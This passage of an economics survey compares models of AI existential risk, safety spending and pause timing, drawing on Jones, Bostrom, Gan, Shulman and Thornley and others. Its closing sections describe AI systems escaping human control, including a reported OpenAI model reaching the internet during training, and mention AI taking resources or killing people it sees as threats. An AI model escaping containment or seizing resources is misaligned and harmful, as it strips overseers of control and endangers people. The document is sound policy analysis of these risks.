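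*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses this to argue for faster growth. In its model, a planner can give up consumption to lower the hazard, and is more willing to do so as people get richer. The hazard may therefore follow a Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling, as pollution has in many growing economies.

A simplified version shows why γ matters. Suppose that giving up 1% of consumption lowers the yearly hazard, h, by 2%. If the planner expects utility to stay at its present level, giving up more is worthwhile until

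h = ρ/(2v − 1)

When ρ is 1% and v is 6, the planner accepts a hazard of 0.09% a year. If γ = 2 and consumption doubles, v rises to 13 and the accepted hazard falls to 0.04%. The accepted hazard roughly halves each time consumption doubles, so the total risk over an endless future is limited to about 8% if consumption grows by 1% a year and about 4% if it grows by 2%.

In this version, humanity has a lasting chance of survival only if γ is above 1 and safety spending is effective enough to let consumption keep growing while technology becomes more dangerous. Under log utility (γ = 1), the hazard falls too slowly. With 1% growth, the total risk reaches about 40% after a thousand years and keeps rising towards certainty. With γ below 1, v has an upper limit, so the hazard never falls below a certain floor.

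The argument depends on someone spending the money on safety. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) allow that faster growth can raise risk if policy fails badly enough. A country that protects the whole world bears the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, and a country in an arms race may refuse to slow down even if it is rich.

Faster growth can also bring the danger sooner. Suppose the next 50 years are safe, the following 50 have a hazard of 1% a year, and all later years are safe. The total risk is 39%. If everything happens twice as fast, the total risk falls to 22%, but all of it comes within the next 50 years, when many people alive today would still be living. Goff (2025) notes that faster development can shorten civilization's life expectancy even while it makes long-term survival more likely. Because faster growth makes the dangerous period both shorter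 and sooner, a total planner prefers it, but a planner who counts only the living may prefer slower growth.

### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with progress

Whether slowing down helps depends on what produces the danger. State risk builds up for as long as people live with a technology, as with nuclear weapons, where every year brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, such as training a stronger AI model, and ends once the step is over.

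If all the risk is state risk, slowing down increases it, because people spend longer at each dangerous level. If it is all transition risk, slowing down makes no difference as long as people eventually take the same steps, though never taking them avoids the risk altogether. Slowing down helps if haste makes each step more dangerous, for instance because developers have less time for tests.

To combine the two kinds of risk, suppose that people become safe once they are four times as rich as today. Until then, they face a state risk of 0.5% a year, and each step carries a transition risk proportional to the speed of growth.

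| Growth | Years until safe | State risk | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 139 | 50% | 1.4% | 51% |
| 2% | 69 | 29% | 2.7% | 31% |
| 7% | 20 | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| 10% | 14 | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 30% | 5 | 2% | 34% | 36% |

The safest growth rate here is about 7%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk, and may easily be high. Below the safest rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

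The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), concludes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper that a pause merely prolongs people's exposure to danger. That would be true if all the risk were state risk, but 2PM also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk. Their 2024 result is about speeding up all technology together. If only frontier AI pauses, the rest of the economy can still grow and people can still become more willing to pay for safety, though they would lose whatever extra wealth and protection AI would have provided.

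The distinction also matters within AI development. Gan considers a rule that cuts the share of computing power a laboratory uses to improve its models from 50% to 7.7%. The most dangerous period of development then lasts 30 months instead of 18. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research accomplishes nothing during the longer period, the rule raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory has each dangerous model for longer.

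Under the same pessimistic assumption, a complete 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The early models are relatively safe to keep, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later moves through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, and Gan warns that even an early pause could do so if the faster catch-up makes each step more dangerous.

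### Rich and poor people alive today

If the formula for v applies across people, poorer people should accept more risk for the same percentage growth. The next table shows each person's risk cutoff when AI raises everyone's consumption growth from 2% to 10% without lengthening lives, at an effective discount rate of 2%.

| Consumption today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 39% | 10% | 7.7% |
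| $40,000 | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $80,000 | 34% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

With γ = 2, the poorest of these three people would accept a one-time extinction risk of 5%, but the other two would not. The ranking also requires that the poorest person share fully in the growth.

Wage evidence from within the United States points the other way. An elasticity of 0.6 implies a higher v for poorer people. To get 10% growth, someone at half the average income would then accept a hazard of up to 1.3% a year, and someone at twice the average would accept up to 2.2%. With γ = 2 instead, the limits are 4% and 0.8%. So it isn't safe to assume that poor people would vote to deploy.

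With γ = 2, v falls below Rosen's minimum of 1 when consumption is under about $11,400 a year, so we can't use the formula to estimate how much risk much of the world would accept.

A planner has to decide how to combine the preferences of rich and poor. Suppose half the people in a society consume $20,000 a year and the other half $80,000, with γ = 2, and AI would raise everyone's consumption by 10% at a 1.5% risk of extinction. This is worth about $1,000 a year to a poorer person, but for a richer person it is as bad as losing about $8,400 a year. A planner who adds up dollars would refuse, while one who adds up utility would accept, because an extra dollar adds 16 times as much utility for the poorer person. US agencies usually avoid this problem by applying one VSL to everyone.

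### The old, the sick and the worst off

Age and health matter as well as income. Bostrom thinks the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. He also finds that the wait becomes even shorter under prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is worse off.

Suppose that a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 more years. Launching now carries a 20% extinction risk, and waiting ten years cuts that to 10%. One person in ten has only five years left, and the rest will live through the decade. A planner who counts everyone equally expects an average of 1,120 more years of life per person from launching now and 1,144 from waiting, so the planner waits. If each year counts 1.5 times as much for those with five years left, the figures become 1,176 and 1,144, and the planner launches now.

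This assumes that the worst off are the people with the fewest years left. Someone of 85 has already had a long life, and a planner who judged people by their whole lives might give priority to the young instead. The "full cup" view goes further and treats a life as complete at around 70. In its strictest form, later years count for nothing, so the 85-year-old has no stake in the decision, while a 30-year-old who expects to reach 80 has 40 years at stake. Launching now leaves an expected 32 of those years, waiting ten years leaves 37, and never launching leaves all 40.

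Under the full cup view, a 30-year-old with five years to live still has a strong reason to want AI soon, because launching now gives that person 32 expected years before age 70, compared with five if AI is launched later or never. The view therefore removes the case for haste on behalf of the old, but not on behalf of people who are dying young.

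## How much to spend on lowering the risk

A planner who lets AI go ahead can still pay to make it less dangerous. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build AI in any case and asks how much income they should give up to lower the one-time extinction risk, δ. He counts only what survival is worth to people alive today.

### A formula for the spending share

Suppose people spend a share s of one year's income on safety and consume the rest. If they raise that spending by 1%, it costs them 0.01 × s/(1 − s) years of consumption. In return the risk falls by η%, where η now measures the effectiveness of safety spending. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so the lower risk is worth 0.01 × η × δ × 180 years. People should spend more until the cost equals the gain:

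s/(1 − s) = η × δ × 180

This has the same form as the rule for health spending.

Jones uses figures he considers low, an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. With that η, doubling the safety budget would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.993%. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP, or about $560 billion for the United States. The risk and the value of life have at least some support from surveys or wage data, but the η of 0.01 is a guess. If the true η is a tenth of that, the budget falls to 0.18% of GDP.

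### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones got the idea for the calculation from the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people and governments cut back activity to avoid infection, and the disease killed around 0.3% of the population. He argues that if Americans gave up that much to reduce a 0.3% risk of death, they might reasonably give up as much to reduce a risk from AI that many experts think is larger. In an earlier paper, Jones, Hall and Klenow assumed a death rate of 0.44% and found that people would have paid 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

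Jones warns against relying on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to lose. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the lost output, and the comparison leaves out the deaths that the lost output prevented. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody knows what would reliably make a very capable AI safe. In one respect, though, the comparison understates the case for spending, because Covid-19 mostly killed old people, who had fewer years left to lose than the average victim of extinction would.

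### Jones's results

In the full model, η is no longer fixed, because each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before. Jones starts with a 1% risk that arrives all at once after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. He sets γ at 2.

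With these assumptions, he finds that the best share is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. He values each of those future lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. More effective spending can lower the best share. If a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the share would fall to 12.5%, because less money would be needed.

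Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable part from none to all of it, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Those shares of runs depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not the odds that a safety budget is worth having. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP.

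### Counting all ten years of the cost

The shares of GDP are too high for Jones's own assumptions. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so removing a 1% risk to all of them is worth $33 trillion. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years would cost $49 trillion. That would remove only a third of the risk, a benefit worth $11 trillion.

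The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. His slides from August 2025 use the same equations. Counting the whole cost requires dividing the value of life by ten, which has the same effect on the best share to spend as dividing the risk by ten. With that correction, his 15.8% is the right answer for a starting risk of 10%, not 1%.

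| Risk before any spending | Jones's method | All ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP a year | nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | nothing |
| 1%, with one future generation | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 23.2% | nothing |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Jones reports the first four results in the middle column, and the others follow from his equations. With the same correction, roughly 85% of his main simulations would justify no spending. The 1.8% from the simple formula is still correct as a share of one year's GDP, but spread over ten years it is 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion, a year.

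Large budgets can still be right if the risk is large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the corrected spending share is 8.3% of GDP a year.

### When to spend nothing

The first dollar is worth spending only if it buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. Let W be what it would be worth to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In Jones's main case, people have 30 of their 40 years left when the danger arrives, and after discounting those are worth about 120 years of consumption. So W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. If a year's GDP removes a share ξ of the removable risk, the first dollar buys roughly ξ × W dollars of safety, and people should spend nothing if

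ξ × W < 1

In the main case, ξ × W is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The exact figure is 0.42, because the first dollars have more effect than the average dollar. Jones's own condition is ξ × T × W < 1, where T is the number of years before the danger arrives, here ten. The left side equals 3, so he concludes that spending is well worthwhile unless ξ, the removable share or the risk itself is several times smaller. T doesn't belong in the condition, however, because the number of years available can't affect whether the first dollar is worth spending.

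The conclusion now depends almost entirely on ξ, and there is no evidence about it because nobody has ever spent a year's GDP on making a technology safe. The first few billion dollars might also lower the risk far more than the model implies, because on the smooth curve Jones uses, the first billion is barely more productive than the thousandth.

A better test is what a particular budget would have to achieve. In his slides, Jones calls $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". At $10 million a life, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the extinction risk by 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 33,000. In his main case, it would lower the risk by 0.001 points. At a 1% risk, the $100 billion is therefore justified only if safety spending works about three times as well as he assumes. That is easy to believe of a field that has had so little money.

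### The ordinary case for preventing catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade.

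They then estimate that a list of measures, including vaccine research, an early-warning system for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even at a low value of $7 million per life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About four-fifths of that benefit goes to Americans alive today.

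These inputs are deliberately unfavorable. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is again effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Jones's main case implies that $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 points, so Shulman and Thornley assume that a dollar buys about 20 times as much safety. Part of the gap is reasonable, because vaccines and pathogen monitoring are better understood than AI safety. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of their list, so a good return on the whole list is little evidence about the AI part. On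 their cautious inputs, however, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by only 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000.

They want governments to stop at measures that pass this test. They argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it.

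### What people would pay to remove the danger

Growiec and Prettner ask for the largest share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to make AI perfectly safe. With log utility and a one-time risk δ, that share is

1 − e^(−δ × (v + g/ρ))

where v is the value of a life-year today and g is growth with AI. For a 10% risk, 30% growth and ρ at 3%, they get 87.5% of consumption.

Two assumptions account for much of this. Growth of 30% a year forever makes the future worth far more than the present, and their v is 10.8 instead of Jones's 6. With a v of 6 and growth of 2%, the payments are still very large, at 49% for a 10% risk and 6.4% for a 1% risk.

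They add that people would pay at least 10% of consumption even at the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. But that figure assumes AI has already taken over the world's decisions, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. In their illustration of LeCun's view, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%. If we include that chance, the payment falls to about 0.14% of consumption, or $26 billion a year for the United States.

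Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", but their figures are upper limits on what people would pay. People might pay 49% of consumption for a guarantee of safety, but no such guarantee is available, and an upper limit doesn't show whether spending another billion dollars would lower the risk.

### Why catastrophes can't be priced one at a time

Dangers other than AI also need money. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society that evaluates each danger separately can make the wrong spending decisions, even if every estimate is correct.

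In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless people prevent them, and each would halve future consumption. People have a γ of 2 and don't discount the future. If they faced only one catastrophe, they would give up 33% of consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If they faced both and could prevent only one, they would give up 40%, because the other will leave them poorer and make each remaining dollar more valuable to them. They would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% they would give up if the two 40% figures could simply be added.

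Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Judged separately, both projects are worth doing, since preventing either catastrophe alone is worth 40%. But once people have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of what they have left, so they should prevent only one. With three catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find a case where it is best to prevent the second and third but not the first, even though the first would be the right choice if people could prevent only one.

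These catastrophes leave survivors. A second extinction risk would reduce what people will pay to prevent the first, because it leaves less future to protect. Both kinds of risk compete for money. If a society with a γ of 2 spent 15.8% of its income on AI safety, each remaining dollar would be worth 41% more, so a program against pandemics would have to do 41% more good per dollar to be worth funding.

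The case for spending to prevent pandemics is also strong. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, counted deaths as well as lost income and found that people would pay 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. None of this affects Shulman and Thornley's list, which costs about 0.13% of GDP a year, because the ordinary test works well for spending that small.

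### Sceptics and current budgets

The economist Joshua Gans heard Jones present his paper and was unconvinced. He thinks the only known way to deal with the danger is to slow AI improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He adds that a superintelligence would kill people only if it felt threatened by them, and that people don't threaten what they find valuable.

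His first point is a serious objection to any large research budget, because if only delay works, η is close to zero for everything else. His claim that delay "ain't happening" is a prediction about what people will do, and it leaves open whether they should delay. His argument about threats is weaker because it covers only an AI that kills in self-defense. Growiec and Prettner's first example of failure is an AI that is indifferent to people and takes the energy and materials they need.

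Gans also reports a calculation by the economist Judith Chevalier that society's spending on asteroid protection implies a value of only about $750,000 per life. At that value, spending $100 billion on AI safety would have to lower the risk by 0.04 percentage points to be justified, instead of 0.003. But governments may spend little on asteroids because they have neglected the problem, and inferring the value of life from spending on a neglected danger will always make that spending appear to be the right amount.

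Actual spending has been tiny. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. Both numbers are out of date and surely too low now. Still, Jones's cautious formula, once corrected, gives $56 billion a year, more than 1,000 times the 2020 figure. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't name the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim still holds after the correction, provided that the money has even a modest effect.

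### A pause as a way to buy safety

Jones's slides list slowing down while investing in safety research as one possible use of the budget. People would then accept delayed growth instead of paying taxes for safety. With γ = 2, postponing a jump from 2% to 10% growth by one year costs about 0.72 years of today's consumption. In Jones's main case, spending that amount on safety would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.8%, so a one-year pause would be better than spending if it lowered the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. With log utility, the pause costs about 8 years of consumption, and spending would almost certainly be cheaper.

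This comparison is rough because Jones built the model for spending. He takes income as given, but a pause changes it, and he leaves out deaths from delaying new medicines. Both losses would be smaller if narrower AI for medical research continued, which he also lists as an option.

The effects of time and money on the risk also depend on each other. Researchers can't finish a five-year study in one year by hiring five times as many people, and a year's delay with no extra research may achieve nothing. The model's curve relates the risk to spending alone, but judging a pause would require one that relates it to both spending and delay. At present, the model could represent a pause only as a longer T, the time before the danger arrives. When Jones raises T from 10 years to 20, the best share to spend each year falls from 15.8% to 10.2%, because people can spread the spending over more years.

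The model would also need to include other developers. Jones described the race to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory expects the others to continue and thinks it may be safer than they are. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, with the revenue going to safety research. The tax would slow every developer that had to pay it, but it would not apply to chips bought in countries without such a tax.

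## How long to wait when waiting makes AI safer

A planner can make AI safer by waiting as well as by spending money. Each year of waiting lowers the one-time extinction risk, δ, if researchers use the year well, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The planner should stop waiting once another year would do more harm than good.

### A rule with two dangers

The simplest timing model, which Bostrom cites as earlier work, has only two dangers. Until AI arrives, humanity faces a yearly background hazard of extinction, h. Deploying AI ends that hazard for good, but it kills everyone with probability δ(t), which depends on the date t. The chance that humanity gets through both is

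e^(−ht) × (1 − δ(t))

Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a share h. It raises the second factor by the fall in δ, divided by 1 − δ. The planner should therefore wait as long as

(yearly fall in δ) / (1 − δ) > h

If safety research lowers δ at a steady rate a, the yearly fall is aδ, and the two sides are equal when

δ = h/(h + a)

We can call this risk the launch threshold. It is usually far below the risk cutoff, δ*, because a planner who can wait doesn't have to choose between launching now and never launching.

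Suppose the background hazard h is 0.1% a year and δ falls by a tenth of its value each year, so a is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The launch threshold is then 0.94%, and if δ starts at 20%, the planner waits 29 years. If h is 1% a year instead, the threshold rises to 8.7% and the wait falls to eight years.

In this model, the planner always deploys AI eventually, however dangerous it is, because a steady hazard would otherwise kill everyone sooner or later. That conclusion is too strong, since the model assigns no value to the centuries people might live before the hazard kills them.

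For people who care only about their own survival, h should be their own death rate. At 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life, the threshold is 19%, and the wait starting from a 20% risk falls from 29 years to five months.

### Counting years of life

Bostrom also counts the years people live while they wait. As in his comparison of launching now with never launching, he assumes people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a safe launch, so the yearly death rates are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400.

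If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about five percentage points. That is worth 5% of 1,400 years, or 70 years per person. Against this, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that has an even chance of success, which costs 2.5% × 50% × 1,400 = 17.5 years. Since people also live an ordinary year while they wait, the net cost is about 16.5 years, and waiting is clearly better. The gain and the cost are equal at a launch threshold of

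(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + a)

At this rate of progress, the threshold is 18.6%, and a 50% risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for other cases, with thresholds from his formula. The first column shows the share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold | Wait if risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
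| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. That seems to be a misprint, because it repeats the neighboring figure and his formula gives 31.4.)

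Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If progress is slow, another year of waiting removes too little risk to justify the deaths it causes. With no progress, the planner launches if the risk is below 97%, the same as Bostrom's cutoff for launching now or never. If progress is fast, the planner waits for a much lower risk, but the risk soon falls to that level. With a starting risk of 50%, the planner waits longest, about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8% a year.

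Suppose people facing a 50% risk learn that research will lower it by only 2% a year instead of 10%. Under Bostrom's model, they should then launch at once instead of waiting nine years. For someone who cares about humanity's survival, the same news should lengthen the wait, from 38 years to 117 in the first model with h at 0.1%. The results differ because people alive today will die long before slow research makes AI much safer, but humanity may survive long enough to benefit.

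Many people also have far more or far fewer years left than the average of 40. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of four months for someone with ten years left and 14 years for someone with 70 years left.

### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The next table shows how each changes the wait when research lowers the risk by 10% a year. Each row includes the refinements from the rows above it.

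| Model | Wait if risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Life twice as good after AI | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Diminishing returns to years of life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

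Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the 1,400 years but not the immediate danger of a failed launch. The effect is much larger when safety progress is slow. If research lowers a 50% risk by only 0.1% a year, discounting raises the best wait from zero to 142 years. Bostrom counts the interests of people alive today. At his constant death rate, only 3% of them would survive that long, and in reality none would, so AI would arrive too late to benefit them.

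A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. If q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year before and after the launch, the launch threshold becomes

[m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ) × q₀/q₁] / (m₀ + ρ + a)

If ρ is 3%, the risk falls by 10% a year and a successful launch would make life twice as good, the threshold for launching is a 25% risk. The threshold never exceeds 34%, however good life would become, so someone who faces a 50% risk should wait at least 3.6 years. The threshold is limited because a better life after the launch increases the loss from dying in the launch as well as the loss from dying before it.

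To account for diminishing returns to additional years of life, Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, which lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 for a 50% risk. For people who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double their remaining years, the wait is about 12 years.

Even with all three refinements, Bostrom finds that the best time to launch is while the risk is still high. When research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the risk at that time is 18 to 22% for every starting risk in the table.

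### When impatience shortens the wait

Bostrom finds that a higher discount rate always lengthens the wait if AI only extends life, but can shorten the wait if AI also makes life much better.

| Discount rate, ρ | Life equally good (50% risk, falls 10% a year) | Life twice as good (50% risk, falls 10% a year) | Life twice as good (80% risk, falls 1% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 12.9 years |
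| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 21.9 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 31.4 years |

Impatience affects the choice to wait in two opposing ways. It shrinks the value of distant centuries, which makes people less willing to risk the decades they already expect and so favors waiting. It also makes them less willing to delay benefits, which favors launching sooner. This second effect disappears if a year of life after the launch is no better than a year before it. If life would be twice as good, each year of waiting delays a large improvement.

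The last column shows that doubling the quality of life isn't always enough. When progress is this slow, people launch while the risk is still above 50%, so an impatient person mostly fears losing the next few decades. From Bostrom's formula, a higher discount rate shortens the wait only if

q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/a

Impatience is a reason to hurry only if life becomes at least 1.23 times as good when research lowers the risk by 10% a year, or 3.4 times as good when it lowers the risk by 1% a year. With γ = 2, greater wealth can make a year of life at most 1.17 times as good, so wealth alone meets neither threshold. Under log utility, a tenfold rise in consumption makes a year 1.38 times as good, which is enough at 10% but not at 1%.

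### A pause once the system exists

The calculation so far assumes that research lowers the risk by the same percentage every year. Bostrom thinks progress will be uneven, because researchers can't fully test a system that doesn't exist yet. Once it exists, they can examine it, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects them to solve the easiest problems first, and progress to slow down after that.

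In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now. Research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The risk falls by 30% in the first 3.6 months and by almost half in the first 16 months. Over the next five years, it falls by only another eighth of its original level.

The best pauses tend to end when safety progress slows. With the same discounting and other refinements as before, the best wait is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. The best wait also depends on the death rate during the pause. If near-complete AI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the wait for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine cut the death rate to its level after a successful launch, the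 wait for a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

Bostrom also asks whether people should speed up development before the system exists. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 50% today, and research lowers it by 5% a year until the system arrives. If people could skip those five years, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If ordinary safety progress were 10% a year, they should launch only 11 months before the system would otherwise have arrived.

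This advice assumes that a system built in a hurry is no harder to make safe than one built slowly. It also depends on people stopping when they have the most to gain from going on.

People might instead keep postponing the launch. A planner with a constant discount rate who intends to launch at a 20% risk will still want to when the risk falls to that level. But many people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, so they may put off the danger again each time the launch is due. Bostrom adds that if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent endless delay, except where one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

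### Ordinary growth and a pause in Jones's model

Bostrom uses a single number for how much better life becomes. Jones's first model follows consumption more closely. In it, people use the AI for a time and then switch it off, and consumption grows only while the AI is on. An extension that Bostrom cites adds ordinary growth while the AI is off. In that version, a pause can also lower the yearly hazard of the AI that people later use.

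Suppose again that consumption grows by 10% a year with AI and 2% without it, that the AI's hazard is 1% a year, and that ρ is 2%. People now keep getting richer after they switch the AI off, so they gain less by keeping it on. Under log utility, the planner runs the AI for 10 years instead of 40, and with γ = 2, the planner never starts it.

In Jones's original model, the planner would start the AI at a hazard of up to 1.7% a year, whatever the value of γ. When the model includes ordinary growth, this limit falls to 1.1% under log utility and 0.6% with γ = 2, because people with a high γ would get most of the gain even without AI.

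If the planner can pause first, and each year of the pause lowers the hazard by 10%, the best pause under log utility is about 23 years, which brings the hazard down to 0.09% a year. With γ = 2, the best pause is about 28 years, which brings it down to 0.05%. The pauses are similar, but the option to pause raises expected utility by 29% under log utility and by only 1% with γ = 2, where the planner would lose little by doing without AI.

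These long pauses depend on the hazard falling for decades. The 29% gain also requires 10% growth to last for a very long time afterwards. Slower safety progress lengthens the wait here, to about 55 years under log utility if the hazard falls by 2% a year. Jones's planner counts everyone who will ever live, so the deaths of people alive today don't limit how long it is worth waiting. The extension also leaves out gains in life expectancy, which would make delay less worthwhile.

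### Learning first when nobody knows how well safety research works

To choose any of these waits, the planner must know how fast research lowers the risk. Gan considers a regulator who has to set the rules before finding out. The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises that no milestone in AI capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't overtake. The most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months at full speed, so with the allowed delay it can last up to 30 months.

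The ceiling on the hazard is about 4.9% a month for three companies combined. Without any safety research, the hazard from using the most advanced model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. In Gan's central case, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the central case, no rule can satisfy both promises.

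Gan proposes that the laboratory devote all of its computing power to safety research for 12 months, then follow the development path it would have followed at full speed, a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development work that would have taken half of the total takes only an eighth. The rest stays on safety research.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the central case. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed even with the central case's higher productivity. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If research is as productive as in the central case, 7.5 months of learning are enough, and customers lose 4.1%.

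These numbers depend largely on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Even the central productivity estimate comes from the group's view that strict outside assessment would cut the risk to about 40%. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion, the same policy would leave a risk of about 2%. Gan doesn't convert risk into money, so a planner deciding whether safety is worth 13% of five years of services still has to put a monetary value on survival.

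### Early or late

Gan's results are less favorable to a late pause than Bostrom's. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start, with the freed computing power used for safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. No later start does better, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting helps only if early lessons also become less useful. If productivity triples and half of what researchers learn is useless by the end, the best time to start is month 9, but this lowers the risk only slightly, from 30% for a pause at the start to 27%.

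Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Gan comes from their assumptions about whether a dangerous system can do harm during a pause. In Bostrom's main scenario, the system does no harm while researchers study it, whereas in Gan's it can escape human control in any month. Under Gan's assumptions, a laboratory that paused just before the last milestone would face a more than 40% chance of catastrophe in the first month. That figure follows from the very high risk Gan starts with, but a system can get out before anyone deploys it, as the OpenAI model that reached the internet in September did while still in training. A late pause is therefore attractive only if developers can reliably contain what they have built.

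Bostrom and Gan also disagree about the computing power that builds up during a pause. Bostrom warns that it could make AI advance explosively when the pause ends. In Gan's policy, this computing power is the main benefit of waiting, because the laboratory uses it for safety and develops AI no faster than before. That works only if someone stops the laboratory from speeding up.

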